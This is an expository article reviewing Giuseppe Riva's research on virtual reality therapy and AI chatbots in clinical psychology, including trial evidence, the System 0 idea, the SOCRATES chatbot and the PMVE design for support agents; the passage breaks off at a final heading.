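# Giuseppe Riva on AI, chatbots and the future of clinical psychology and mental health

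## Virtual reality in the clinic before chatbots

Giuseppe Riva is an Italian psychologist who has worked since the 1990s on using computers in psychological treatment, first with virtual reality and more recently with artificial intelligence. He is a full professor at the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart in Milan, where he directs the Humane Technology Lab. He also founded and directs the Applied Technology for Neuro-Psychology Lab at Istituto Auxologico Italiano, a research hospital. His subjects, according to Top Italian Scientists' *Giuseppe Riva*, include eating disorders, obesity and disturbances in how people experience their own bodies. Since 2024 he has written, mostly with co-authors, about what chatbots might do in mental health care.

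A chatbot, or conversational agent, is a program that talks with a person in text or speech. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce language. The therapeutic alliance is the bond between client and therapist, together with their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. Presence, the central idea in Riva's earlier work, is the feeling of being inside a virtual place, or of being there with someone.

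### How treatment in virtual reality works

In virtual reality, a person usually wears a headset that shows a computer-generated scene. Sensors track the head and software redraws the scene as it moves, so someone who looks left sees what lies to the left. Clinicians use virtual reality mostly for exposure therapy, in which a patient faces a feared situation in graded steps until the fear subsides. The virtual scene replaces the real situation, or the patient's effort to imagine it.

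Virtual reality has been used to treat agoraphobia, a fear of crowded or open places that often comes with panic attacks. *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders* (Ghorayeb, Kalahasthi and Hosseini-Kamkar, 2026) describes a treatment by Vincelli and colleagues with four settings: a lift, a supermarket, an underground railway and a large square. The therapist picks one, such as the supermarket, and uses a menu to adjust how much in it is likely to provoke anxiety. The patient puts on the headset and, if the scene is convincing, feels that she is there. Her anxiety rises although she knows that the shop is an image. She stays, and the therapist helps her with the techniques that the treatment adds to exposure, such as breathing exercises or re-examining the thought that something terrible is about to happen. Once her anxiety has come down, the therapist makes the scene harder.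 In a related treatment by Meyerbroeker and colleagues, this meant gradually adding people to the supermarket, the metro station and the square.

Exposure in virtual reality depends on presence, because a patient who feels that she is looking at a screen has little to fear. But more presence does not reliably lead to more recovery. Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2019) conclude in *Neuroscience of Virtual Reality* that presence is necessary but not sufficient. They cite a study by Price and Anderson in which feeling present allowed phobic anxiety to arise during exposure but did not contribute to the outcome. Similarly, Ghorayeb and colleagues discuss a trial by Krijn and colleagues on fear of heights, which compared a headset with a projection system that gives stronger presence. The two systems did not differ significantly in effectiveness.

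Riva's group developed a different procedure for eating and weight disorders, which works on a patient's memory of an event. Cesa, Manzoni and colleagues (2013) describe its four phases in *Virtual Reality for Enhancing the Cognitive Behavioral Treatment of Obesity*, a trial with Riva as last author. First, the patient relives in an interview an event that created or reinforced her negative body image; the protocol's example is a woman whose boyfriend teased her. Second, the clinician recreates the setting, such as a school corridor, from the software's stock of scenes. In the third phase, the patient goes through the event again from her own viewpoint, says what she feels, and works out what would have had to happen for her to feel better. If she calls herself "inferior" or "hateful", she and the therapist look for descriptive words to replace the label. In the fourth phase, she sees her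 own virtual figure from the outside and steps in to calm it and answer the insult, while the therapist asks how the scene looks to a third person.

### Riva's account of why it works

Many authors attribute the results to control, since the therapist decides what appears and the patient is in a safe and private place. Riva and colleagues accept this and also make the more ambitious claim that virtual reality and the brain share a basic mechanism, which they call embodied simulation.

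The argument starts from predictive coding, the theory that the brain maintains a model of the body and the space around it, uses the model to predict sensations, and corrects it when a prediction fails. The model covers the inner organs and limb movements as well as sight and sound. On this account, presence depends on the difference between predicted and actual sensations. A virtual-reality system also maintains a model of the body and its surroundings. It detects a movement, computes what the person should see next, and displays it. The closer the system's model is to the brain's, the more present the person feels.

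Riva and colleagues argue that the brain treats as its own whichever body best explains the sensations it receives, so changing those sensations may change how the body feels. In a technique called body swapping, the patient sees a virtual body of a different shape or size in place of her own and comes to feel, to some degree, that it is hers.

The four-phase procedure is based on another of Riva's ideas, the allocentric lock hypothesis ("allocentric" here means from an observer's viewpoint). People with obesity or eating disorders may carry a remembered image of their body as others see it, which is no longer updated by what they see and feel. A woman could then lose a lot of weight and still experience the body she hated. The procedure moves her between her own viewpoint and the observer's to try to unlock the memory.

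Much of this is hypothesis, and Riva and colleagues mostly say so. They call predictive coding "an increasingly popular hypothesis", write that a disturbed body model might cause various psychiatric and neurological conditions, and make their larger programme, "embodied medicine", conditional on that being true. The description of the technology is ordinary engineering, and experiments have shown that people can come to feel that a virtual body is their own. The weakest part of the argument is the inference that virtual reality can treat the brain because the two work alike. Both may run on prediction without one being able to repair the other, and a patient might improve simply because she rehearsed a hard situation with a therapist beside her. The account is also incomplete, as Riva and colleagues point out, because virtual reality reproduces sight and hearing well but cannot yet imitate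 signals from the heart, the gut or the organs of balance, which the theory counts as part of the body model. They propose wearable devices that would stimulate these with sound and vibration.

Few studies have directly tested body swapping in people with obesity. *Exploring Virtual Reality for Body Image Assessment and Psychological Interventions* (Corno, Zamora and colleagues, 2025) found two, one of them a single-case study. In the other, 15 women with obesity and 15 of normal weight saw a slender virtual body in place of their own while they felt touches on the abdomen in time with touches on the virtual one. Afterwards they overestimated their hip circumference less, but their estimates of hip and abdomen width did not change. Neither study included a follow-up. In *Virtual body image exercises for people with obesity*, a 2025 pilot study from outside Riva's group, two questionnaires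 on body perception showed no significant change.

### The group's clinical studies

Cesa and colleagues randomized 90 women with severe obesity and binge eating disorder to three groups. All were assigned a six-week hospital programme of diet, exercise, and nutritional and psychological support. One group had only this programme, while a second had 15 added sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. The third also had 15 added sessions, but the ten individual ones used virtual reality for the body-image procedure and for practice in settings such as a restaurant or a supermarket. Twenty-four women dropped out, 20 of them from the two groups without virtual reality, leaving 66 in the analysis.

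Every group lost between six and seven kilograms in hospital, and binge eating stopped. A year later, the virtual-reality group had kept the weight off, averaging 96.9 kg at discharge and 96.0 kg at follow-up. The CBT group had gone from 99.5 to 101.0 kg, and the hospital-only group from 105.0 to 109.3 kg. Of the 27 women in the virtual-reality group, 44% had maintained or increased their weight loss, compared with 11% of the 19 who had the hospital programme alone. But so had 40% of the 20 women in the CBT group, and that comparison comes closest to showing what virtual reality added. Binge eating returned in all three groups, with no significant difference between them.

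The one-year figures are also uncertain, because only 44 women replied, by post, and the researchers assumed that each of the others had regained 3.6 kg. At discharge, only the virtual-reality group had improved on a questionnaire about avoiding situations that provoke worry over one's appearance, but too few women completed it a year later to tell whether the improvement lasted. Cesa and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not show whether the treatment had acted on the allocentric lock.

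A larger trial followed the same plan. In *Virtual Reality-Enhanced Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Morbid Obesity*, Manzoni, Cesa and colleagues (2016) randomized 163 women and again found no difference between the groups at discharge. At one year, 48% of the virtual-reality group had kept or increased their weight loss, compared with 29% of the CBT group and 11% of the hospital-only group. The gap between virtual reality and CBT was wider than in the first trial, but it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). Corno and colleagues add that follow-up data existed for 113 of the women and that loss to follow-up was greatest in the hospital-only group.

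Together the two trials are fair evidence that CBT with virtual reality maintains weight loss better than a hospital stay alone. The evidence that it works better than ordinary CBT is only suggestive. Riva and colleagues went further in 2019, writing that four randomized trials in eating and weight disorders had shown virtual reality to be more effective than CBT at follow-up.

Therapists ran the sessions in both trials, but after Italy's first COVID-19 lockdown Riva's group tried a treatment without a therapist. *A Virtual Reality-Based Self-Help Intervention for Dealing with the Psychological Distress* (Riva, Bernardelli and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 40 adults who were given a one-week programme called COVID Feel Good. Each day they watched a ten-minute, 360-degree video of a Japanese garden with a spoken relaxation exercise, then did a task with another person, such as working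 on self-esteem or sharing personal memories. The study had no randomized control group; the researchers compared the week of treatment with a week of waiting before it. Depression, stress and general distress fell during the treatment but not during the wait, and the gains held two weeks later. Hopelessness did not improve significantly, and neither did anxiety on the main questionnaire. People who sign up for a programme often report feeling better whatever it contains, and this design cannot separate that effect from the effect of the programme's content.

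Outcomes did not differ between the 18 participants who used a cheap cardboard headset and the 22 who watched on YouTube. Because participants chose their own format and the groups were small, this is a poor test of immersion. The result still fits awkwardly with a theory that relies so heavily on presence.

Later studies tested the programme in other countries. In *COVID Feel Good*, a 2022 German evaluation with 38 people that again used a waiting period for comparison, anxiety fell along with depression and stress. All three also fell in *Effectiveness of a Virtual-Reality-Based Self-Help Intervention for Lowering the Psychological Burden*, a 2023 trial in Iran that, unlike the German study, randomized its participants. Hopelessness did not improve in either study.

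### Where the evidence stands now

The evidence for virtual reality is strongest for anxiety. Ghorayeb and colleagues reviewed 41 randomized trials across psychiatric diagnoses and found that virtual reality did better than waiting lists and other inactive comparisons. For specific phobias, agoraphobia with panic, and social anxiety, it generally worked about as well as real-life exposure. For post-traumatic stress, it matched treatment in which patients relive the event in imagination, but was not reliably better. The trials differed too much in equipment, length and outcome measures for the reviewers to pool them into one estimate. They consider the evidence on depression, addiction and psychosis preliminary, and their review included only four trials on eating disorders.

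The body-image work, the part most distinctively Riva's, has a narrower evidence base. Corno and colleagues found five studies of virtual reality in psychological treatment for body image in people with obesity. All came from one Italian research group, and all the patients were women in hospital. Every study used virtual reality as part of the same larger treatment package, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from virtual reality. Above all, the field lacks a trial by another group that tests the body-image module on its own.

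The clinician seems to matter more for some problems than for others. For spider phobia, Miloff and colleagues found that a three-hour automated programme with a virtual therapist was no worse than a session of real exposure led by a human therapist, though a person was on hand during the programme for technical and emotional support. For social anxiety, Kampmann and colleagues found that real exposure brought broader improvement than virtual exposure. Ghorayeb and colleagues think the uneven results for this disorder are partly due to differences in how much a therapist took part.

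Riva's clinical work tends to use sessions guided by a clinician. In the treatments his group designed for eating and weight disorders, the patient has an experience that involves her body, in a virtual place where she feels present. A clinician chooses the scene, watches her reaction and helps her make sense of it. Riva and colleagues count the therapist's control over the experience among the main strengths of virtual reality. COVID Feel Good did not use a clinician, but it was for people without a major mental disorder, at a time when face-to-face care was hard to get.

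## From diagnostic aid to conversational support, 2024 and 2025

In February 2024, Dakanalis, Wiederhold and Riva made a general case for AI in mental health care in *Artificial Intelligence*. They note that nearly one adult in five has a mental health problem, that suicide is a leading cause of death among young people, and that services are under strain. They point to AI's progress in finding early signs of physical illness in medical images, and expect it to help with mental disorders too. The argument is not Riva's alone, since Antonios Dakanalis, of the University of Milan-Bicocca, was the first and corresponding author.

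### Uses in assessment

They name prediction as the first use. A predictive model learns from the records of people who did or did not later develop a disorder, and estimates the risk for someone new. A clinician could use the estimate to decide whom to see first.

Software can also analyse patterns in a person's word choice and subject matter when they write, and features such as pace, pitch and pauses when they speak. Clinicians already listen for some of these speech features, since a slow, flat voice can be a sign of depression. Software would give them measurements to compare from one visit to the next.

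Wearable devices record signals such as heart rate, movement and sleep. A clinician could use these signals to learn about the weeks between appointments, which she otherwise has to reconstruct from the patient's memory. Remote monitoring combines the signals and alerts someone when they change, for example when a person with bipolar disorder begins to sleep far less than usual.

Dakanalis and colleagues want AI to complement clinicians, not replace them, and they worry about biased data and about patients becoming detached. Another reason to keep a clinician involved is that screening for an uncommon disorder can produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people screened will develop a disorder, and a program correctly flags 80% of them and correctly clears 80% of everyone else. It flags 16 of the 20, but also 196 people who will stay well. Only about one warning in 13 is right,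 and somebody has to interview all 212 people to find out which.

Riva and Massimo Chiriatti, the chief technology and innovation officer of Lenovo Italy, included the article in the Humane Technology Lab's book *Humane Artificial Intelligence*, which they edited and published in December 2025. By then the group had built its own chatbot, and Riva and Chiriatti had developed a theory of how AI affects thinking.

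### System 0 and the hybrid model

Chiriatti, Riva and colleagues introduced System 0 in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. The name extends psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. System 0 is the AI that selects and ranks information before either begins, including search engines, recommendation systems and language models. People start thinking from what these programs present. In *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, Riva (2025) places this layer outside the individual mind and stresses that people seldom notice it.

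The idea matters for clinical work because people often consult software before a professional. A woman who wakes at night with a tight chest and a racing heart might type her symptoms into a chatbot. If the first answer is about heart disease, she may spend the rest of the night in fear, whereas an answer about panic attacks may lead her to remember the episode as panic and describe it that way to her doctor.

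Riva thinks researchers can measure such effects. He proposes experiments that take AI away from people who are used to it, to see how much they have come to depend on it. The same method could test whether people who have used a support chatbot for some months cope better or worse without it.

In *Intelligenza Artificiale in Psicologia*, Riva, Rossi and colleagues (2025) discuss AI tools for psychological support, including therapeutic chatbots. They claim that AI can offer continuous support, lower the barriers of cost and distance, use data about the individual to tailor help, monitor symptoms in real time, and reduce the stigma of seeking help.

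The claims about continuous support, cost and distance almost follow from the use of software, which runs at any hour and costs little per conversation, but these benefits matter little unless the support works. The other claims need their own evidence. Personalization has to improve the help as well as change it, and monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the results. Less stigma is plausible because people can type at home instead of sitting in a waiting room, but the same privacy could make it easier to put off seeing a professional.

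Riva and colleagues also list drawbacks, including over-reliance, bias, a lack of empathy and risks to privacy. To limit these, they propose "System Zero", a hybrid of AI and human care.

System 0 had a different meaning in 2024, when it described something that already happens to people, mostly without their knowledge. In Università Cattolica's *Prof. Riva publishes in Nature*, Riva speaks of AI producing content "over which we have no control". The hybrid model, by contrast, is a recommendation about how to organize care, and it makes sense only if professionals have control.

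In *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, Riva, Sajno and colleagues (2025) describe System 0 as a layer that processes information first but depends on people to interpret it. A hybrid service could work the same way, with a program summarizing a patient's messages and sleep data for the week and a psychologist deciding what they mean.

But the theory applies to the psychologist too. She starts from a summary she did not write, and may never learn what the program left out. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people think together with AI, describes the general problem, in which the human keeps nominal control while the AI shapes how she understands the situation. A clinician's approval is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, unless she can look at the original messages and data.

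### SOCRATES, the group's own chatbot

In *SOCRATES*, Frisone, Pupillo and colleagues (2025), with Riva as last author, present a support chatbot based on ChatGPT. It is meant to help users reflect on their thoughts and emotions through Socratic dialogue.

It is not entirely clear how the group adapted ChatGPT for this. The title of the 2025 article describes the model as "fine-tuned". Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, which changes the model's internal parameters. But *Toward clinical integration of generative AI in mental health* (Frisone, Pupillo and colleagues, 2026), in which the same four authors set out their PMVE framework for support agents, cites SOCRATES as an example of a custom GPT with a knowledge base.

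A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with standing instructions and, often, a collection of documents, without changing the underlying model. When a user writes a message, the software searches the documents for relevant passages, and the model uses them in its reply. The 2026 article discusses fine-tuning separately and does not mention SOCRATES there. SOCRATES is most likely a custom GPT, and "fine-tuned" in the title probably means "carefully adjusted", although a single system can combine fine-tuning with a custom GPT's instructions and documents.

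The difference matters to anyone who wants to check or copy the chatbot. A psychologist can read the documents in a knowledge base and replace a bad one, but nobody can read what a fine-tuned model has learned about, say, responding to a suicidal user.

The group tested the chatbot's usability with young workers and reports that even a brief conversation could seem meaningful, intuitive and emotionally supportive. That is a sensible first test, but usability ratings cannot show that anyone's distress fell or that SOCRATES helped more than ordinary ChatGPT would have. In 2026 Frisone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study measuring how much this kind of adaptation adds to psychological support.

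SOCRATES is easy to confuse with Socrates 2.0, a separate program at Rush University in the United States. *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0* tested the feasibility of that program with 61 participants, and its results do not apply to the Italian chatbot.

### Chatbots compared with therapists

The group has so little evidence about its own chatbot that it relies on other researchers' comparisons of software with human therapists. In an early one, *Can You Tell the Difference?*, Cristea, Sucala and David (2013) asked 138 professionals to rate two sessions, one with a trained human therapist and one with an "Eliza program". Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in the 1960s to imitate a therapist who mostly reflects the client's words back. The professionals mostly rated the human higher on every dimension. Those who practised CBT distinguished the two more clearly on specific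 skills, such as approaching the problem correctly, but not on qualities shared across therapies, such as empathy.

Frisone and colleagues (2025) write that users in this study perceived human and chatbot therapists as equally human-like. However, the raters were professionals judging someone else's session, and the summary omits their preference for the human. In a fuller 2026 account, the group mentions a difference in quality between the two performances but does not say which was better.

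The group relies most on a more recent study, *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), which compared ChatGPT 4.0 with 13 therapists on 18 short scenarios from couple therapy. In a sample scenario given to ChatGPT, one partner has been feeling very low and tells the other that hearing "snap out of it" makes them feel misunderstood. Nine of the therapists had a background in couple therapy. All knew they were competing with ChatGPT, and they had a month to write their replies.

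The researchers gave ChatGPT a detailed prompt explaining the qualities it should aim for, including empathy, cultural competence and a good therapeutic alliance. For each scenario, the therapists then voted for the best of their colleagues' replies, and the research team chose the best of ChatGPT's. The final comparison used only these selected replies.

A panel of 830 people, representative of the US population, read the winning replies. For each scenario, participants saw either the therapist's reply or ChatGPT's, chosen at random. They rated the reply on five questions and guessed who had written it. They recognized therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time, which is little better than chance. On a combined scale from 5 to 35, ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the therapists 26.1. Hatch and colleagues report this as a large effect, although the difference is 1.6 points.

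Ratings varied much more with who participants thought had written the reply. Replies averaged 29.5 when participants attributed them to a therapist and 23.8 when they attributed them to ChatGPT. Hatch and colleagues suspect "technophobia". Frisone and colleagues accept that explanation and write that the bias emerges when users are informed about the source. But participants were guessing the source, and some may have attributed a reply to ChatGPT because they disliked it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to tell participants who wrote each reply, sometimes falsely, before they rated it.

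ChatGPT's replies were also nearly twice as long as the therapists'. To check whether this mattered, Hatch and colleagues had language software score all 36 replies. ChatGPT scored higher on empathy and on connecting with the client, but neither advantage was reliable once the researchers allowed for length and the kinds of words used. With so few replies the estimates were rough, and the check did not cover the panel's own ratings, so length may still be one reason readers preferred ChatGPT.

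Frisone and colleagues nevertheless cite the study to support the general claim that conversational agents "consistently score higher" than professionals on the factors common to successful therapies. They also quote its warning that the "AI-therapist train" may already have left the station to support their view that hesitant clinical institutions risk falling behind. The study used only one model, one prompt and 18 scenarios, which is limited evidence for such broad claims.

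The larger problem is that nobody in the study received therapy. Readers judged replies to invented couples, and only 18% of these readers had ever been in couple therapy. A reply that pleases a reader may not help the couple, because a therapist sometimes has to tell one partner something unwelcome.

Each exchange also ended after a single reply. In treatment, the client responds, misses a session, or reveals after six weeks that there is violence at home, and the therapist has to adapt. The therapeutic alliance develops over those weeks, but Hatch and colleagues measured it by asking whether one written reply showed understanding of the speaker. They acknowledge that their scenarios are a hypothetical "snapshot" and may not generalize to actual therapy.

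They also cite somewhat closer work by Vowels and colleagues, who gave 20 people a single supervised session with ChatGPT about their relationships. The participants found it realistic and thorough. The study did involve a conversation, but one session followed by an interview cannot show whether a relationship improved.

Hatch and colleagues suggest that a supervised chatbot could take on some of the coaching in online programmes for couples, which already employ coaches who have limited time and lack full clinical training. This use is more modest than replacing a therapist, and it is close to the adjunctive support that Riva's group favours, meaning help that accompanies professional care or fills gaps in it. Researchers could test it directly by randomly assigning couples in such a programme to a human coach or a chatbot and measuring how their relationships fare some months later.

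## The 2026 design for a psychological-support agent

The group's fullest plan for a support chatbot is the PMVE framework, named after its three layers: personalization, multimodality and virtual entity. Fabio Frisone and colleagues published it in *Frontiers in Public Health* in March 2026 as a perspective article, a format for argument rather than new data. Frisone and Chiara Pupillo drafted the text, and Riva supervised the work and reviewed the drafts. The group submitted the article in March 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

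The framework responds to the group's view that current chatbots interact poorly and do little to help people reflect on themselves. A therapist can notice that a client looks away when she mentions her father, and can decide whether to ask about it. A chatbot that receives only typed words misses this and tends to produce a fluent answer where a good question would help more. In the PMVE design, personalization supplies psychological knowledge and a suitable manner, multimodality adds a voice, and the virtual entity adds a body.

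### Personalization

The personalization layer that Frisone and colleagues describe mostly adapts a general language model to psychological work, covering both the knowledge the model can use and how it should respond. The layer also includes personalization in the usual sense of fitting a service to one user.

They propose three ways to supply the knowledge: retrieval-augmented generation, fine-tuning, and a curated knowledge base. They cite SOCRATES as an example of the last. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model looks up passages in a chosen set of documents and bases its answer on them.

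| Method | What it changes | What it suits | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation | The text the model reads before it answers | Teaching about a condition, with sources the user can check | The quality of the documents; private material may surface in answers |
| Fine-tuning | The model's internal parameters | A steady, supportive style over a long conversation | Good example conversations are scarce and costly; the model may memorize sensitive details |
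| Curated knowledge base | The documents a custom GPT can search | Content that seldom changes | The collection goes out of date unless someone maintains it |

A system called Mind Companion shows how retrieval works in practice. Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, describe how they cut therapy manuals into passages of 200 to 300 tokens, units usually a little shorter than a word. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the user's message, *m*, and compares it with each passage, *c*:

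similarity = (*m* · *c*) / (‖*m*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. It is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Mind Companion takes the five closest passages, drops any that score 0.4 or less, and adds the rest to the model's instructions with their sources. When no passage is close enough, a cautious agent can reply that it has no good answer. Frisone and colleagues list this as an advantage of retrieval, and cite evaluations in which retrieval reduced invented answers when the documents were reliable.

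Fine-tuning is better suited to shaping how a model responds than to teaching it facts. A model trained on many conversations in which the helper listens before suggesting anything may do the same without being told to. Frisone and colleagues cite studies in which such models used support strategies more consistently and human raters preferred their responses.

Two of the three methods overlap. A custom GPT also searches its documents by meaning, so its knowledge base is a simple form of retrieval. The main choice is therefore between supplying documents, which a psychologist can correct, and fine-tuning the model. Frisone and colleagues know of no randomized trial comparing retrieval with fine-tuning on outcomes that matter to patients.

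The response instructions give the agent a fixed role, which is to support the user alongside professional care without diagnosing. It should listen reflectively, restating what the user seems to feel so that they can correct it. It should also admit uncertainty and clarify the situation before giving advice. For example, if a user writes that he has stopped sleeping, advice about coffee won't help if a newborn baby is keeping him awake. The instructions also include rules for referring a user in danger to a human.

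A language model may follow good instructions most easily when the stakes are low. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked four psychologists to check a model's replies to an actor playing a stressed first-year student. The psychologists often approved replies to calm or moderately stressed messages without changes, but they frequently rewrote replies to highly stressed messages, finding those replies vague, lacking in empathy or "robotic". The test was small and the student's distress was acted, but the result supports keeping a person involved in the harder conversations.

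Language and culture are another difficulty. Models can converse in many languages, but people express distress differently across cultures, and a model trained mostly on one culture's texts might misclassify a common expression of grief as a physical complaint. Frisone and colleagues therefore want local data and continued testing.

### Multimodality

This layer adds speech, so an agent could use the sound of a person's voice as well as the words. Software would measure pitch, changes in loudness, small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal cords, the length of pauses and the time the person takes to answer. A model trained on labelled recordings would turn these measurements into an estimate, such as "probably anxious", and combine it with the meaning of the words. The agent could then speak more slowly and softly, or wait longer before replying.

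Emotion is hard to recognize from speech because the same speech pattern can have many causes. Long pauses may come from sadness, but also from tiredness, a poor connection or the effort of speaking a second language. Frisone and colleagues warn that accuracy varies with the recording and the speaker's background and culture, and that noise causes errors. They want agents to signal uncertainty and to tell users when emotion recognition is on.

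Adding sound to text does not always improve a model's estimate of emotion. The editorial *Generative AI and large language models in medicine* describes a study by Manir and colleagues of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. A model that used both words and acoustic measurements judged emotional tone no better than one that used words alone. Human raters also often disagreed about what the speakers felt, so the researchers had no reliable standard for training or testing a model.

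Signals can also conflict. *Emotionally adaptive support*, a review of emotion-recognition systems that Frisone and colleagues cite, gives the example of a patient who says she feels good while shaking her head. To an engineer this is a problem of combining two inputs, but to a therapist it may be the most interesting moment of the session. An agent that averaged the two signals into "neutral" would miss the conflict, so it would do better to ask the patient about it.

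Frisone and colleagues cite research in which voice increased trust and emotional connection. But they acknowledge that most studies of emotion-sensitive voice systems are correlational, and that no long-term study has established that an adaptive voice causes psychological change. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks. They detected no significant effects of voice on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. This gives little reason to expect much from voice alone, but the experiment tested ordinary chatbot use, and a voice might still help in psychological treatment.

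One of the group's technical complaints is that slow replies disrupt conversation, but this problem is becoming less serious. *CyberSelf* (2026), which presents a virtual-reality support system, reports spoken replies within about three seconds, compared with up to 30 seconds in an earlier system.

### The virtual entity

"Virtual entity" is the group's own term for an agent that personalization and multimodality have made into something more than a generic chatbot. It can take three forms:

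- A conversational agent with static embodiment (CASE) has a still image, such as a profile picture.
- A non-immersive embodied conversational agent (NIECA) is an animated figure on an ordinary screen, whose lips and face move as it speaks.
- An immersive embodied conversational agent (IECA) is a character in virtual reality, who seems to share a space with the user.

Frisone and colleagues argue that at each level users feel more immersed and their bond with the agent deepens, from a basic exchange of messages to what they call an "inter-entity experience". They say a still image may be enough for simple work on thoughts but has limited emotional effect, while an immersive character adds gesture, posture and physical distance.

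This layer of the design draws on Riva's virtual-reality work. His group's earlier treatments relied on presence mostly as the feeling of being in a place, whereas the new layer relies more on the feeling of being there with someone. A program inside the scene now does much of the talking, so some of the control that Riva and colleagues valued in virtual reality passes from the therapist to the software. Frisone and colleagues reserve this layer for supervised sessions that follow a protocol.

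Immersive agents already exist. Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, created Xaia, in which an avatar leads a conversation in a setting such as a creek-side meadow or a beach. Users can also meditate and do breathing exercises there. In *Feasibility of combining spatial computing and AI for mental health support*, Spiegel, Liran and colleagues (2024) tested an early version that used the language model GPT-4. The study assessed feasibility, not whether Xaia works better than another treatment.

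Headsets make this level expensive. Apple's Vision Pro cost $3,500 when Xaia became available on it, according to Fierce Biotech. Cheaper models exist, but a clinic may need many headsets and must also pay for software licences and staff training. Some users get motion sickness, and people with balance disorders, migraine or epilepsy may be unable to take part. Treatment at home needs a stable connection and someone to supervise remotely. These demands make it harder to meet the aim of reaching people who have little access to care, and Frisone and colleagues accept that immersion will not always be the best choice.

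### The three scenarios

Frisone and colleagues illustrate the framework with three uses, each more complex and immersive than the last. The simplest is first-level psychological support from an agent with a still image. It needs no special equipment, so it is the easiest to offer widely and to test. The researchers expect such services to reach more people and shorten waiting lists.

In the next scenario, an animated figure on a screen teaches a user about anxiety using retrieved content. The following invented example shows how the layers might handle one message.

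A woman might tell the figure on her laptop, "My heart was pounding on the bus this morning, so I got off two stops early." Software transcribes the sentence and measures her voice. Because she speaks quickly, with few pauses, the program estimates that she is anxious, although she may have just climbed the stairs. A safety check finds no sign of immediate danger. The retrieval software then finds two relevant passages, one explaining that panic can make the heart race and the other that escaping a feared situation brings relief but can keep the fear going.

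The instructions require the agent to reflect and clarify first, and do not allow it to tell her that she had a panic attack. The model therefore writes a short reply that acknowledges how frightening the journey sounds and asks whether this has happened before and whether a doctor has looked into it. The agent speaks the reply slowly, and the figure's lips and expression match the words. If she answers that a doctor has found nothing wrong and that she now avoids buses, the agent can explain how avoidance works and show her the source. If she has not seen a doctor, it should first suggest that she see one.

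Nearly all the benefit in this example comes from personalization. The same question and explanation could appear as plain text. The voice and the moving figure are worth adding only if they make the woman more willing to answer, more likely to return or better able to use what she learns.

The third scenario is an immersive character for people with post-traumatic stress disorder. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for virtual reality exposure therapy (VRET)*, a systematic review, includes an earlier study by ter Heijden and Brinkman of virtual conversations as exposure for social anxiety. They compared choosing the character's reply by how long the patient had spoken, by keywords from a fixed list, and by keywords suited to that point in the conversation. A language model can respond to whatever the patient says, which makes the character more convincing but less predictable. Unpredictability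 is a disadvantage in trauma treatment because the therapist needs to control how much the patient faces at once.

This scenario has the weakest support of the three. Virtual reality has not reliably worked better than imagined exposure in treating post-traumatic stress, and Frisone and colleagues themselves warn that immersion can harm some people with trauma-related disorders.

### Mind Companion

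Mind Companion appeared in June 2026 and comes from ETH Zurich and the University of Lucerne, not Riva's group. It is close to the middle level of the PMVE design because it pairs retrieval from therapy manuals with a speaking, animated figure on a phone. It uses acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which helps people make room for painful thoughts and act on their values.

After each statement by the user, the system records facts about the user's life, looks for psychological processes that ACT addresses, estimates emotions and checks for danger. Kamber and colleagues run these four analyses while the model is writing its reply, to avoid a delay, so the results influence the next reply, not the current one. A supervising clinician can also read the results. The system stores up to 100 facts per user, which is personalization in the everyday sense.

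The system estimates emotion from the transcript, not from the sound of the voice. In one of the group's examples, "Nobody cares about me" might score 0.6 for sadness on a scale from 0 to 1. To stop a single remark from dominating, the system updates its estimate for the session by adding 60% of the new score to 40% of the old estimate. If the old estimate was 0.2, the new one is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. The system would still miss distress that a person reveals in her voice but not in her words.

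Kamber and colleagues evaluated the replies using transcripts of 45 real ACT sessions with 15 clients. The language model GPT-5.2 picked out emotionally intense moments, and the researchers kept 320 after dropping those where the therapist had answered with only a few words. Three language models wrote replies to the same moments, and another model scored them against the therapists' replies. All three models that wrote replies scored higher than the therapists, with GPT-5.2 averaging 6.53 out of 7 and the therapists 4.67.

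Eleven mental health professionals then each compared ten pairs of replies without knowing which came from a person. They rated GPT-5.2's replies 5.30 on average and the therapists' replies 3.52. The gap was largest for collaboration, or how much a reply invited the client to take part in the work.

These ratings have the same weakness as the earlier comparison of ChatGPT with couple therapists, because the raters judged single written replies. GPT-5.2's replies averaged 84 words and the therapists' averaged 30, but a therapist can do a great deal with a nod or a short "go on". The professionals also considered only 38% of the therapists' replies consistent with ACT, although the transcripts came from ACT sessions in a study that had found the treatment highly effective. Either the selected moments were unusual or ratings of isolated replies are a poor guide to good therapy.

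Kamber and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that they did not evaluate the animated figure, the safety checks or the system's usability. The experiment also did not test GPT-5.2 without the manuals and analyses, so it cannot show how much they improved the replies. Mind Companion shows that engineers can build much of the PMVE design, but it provides no evidence on whether a visible body helps.

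### Whether deeper immersion improves outcomes

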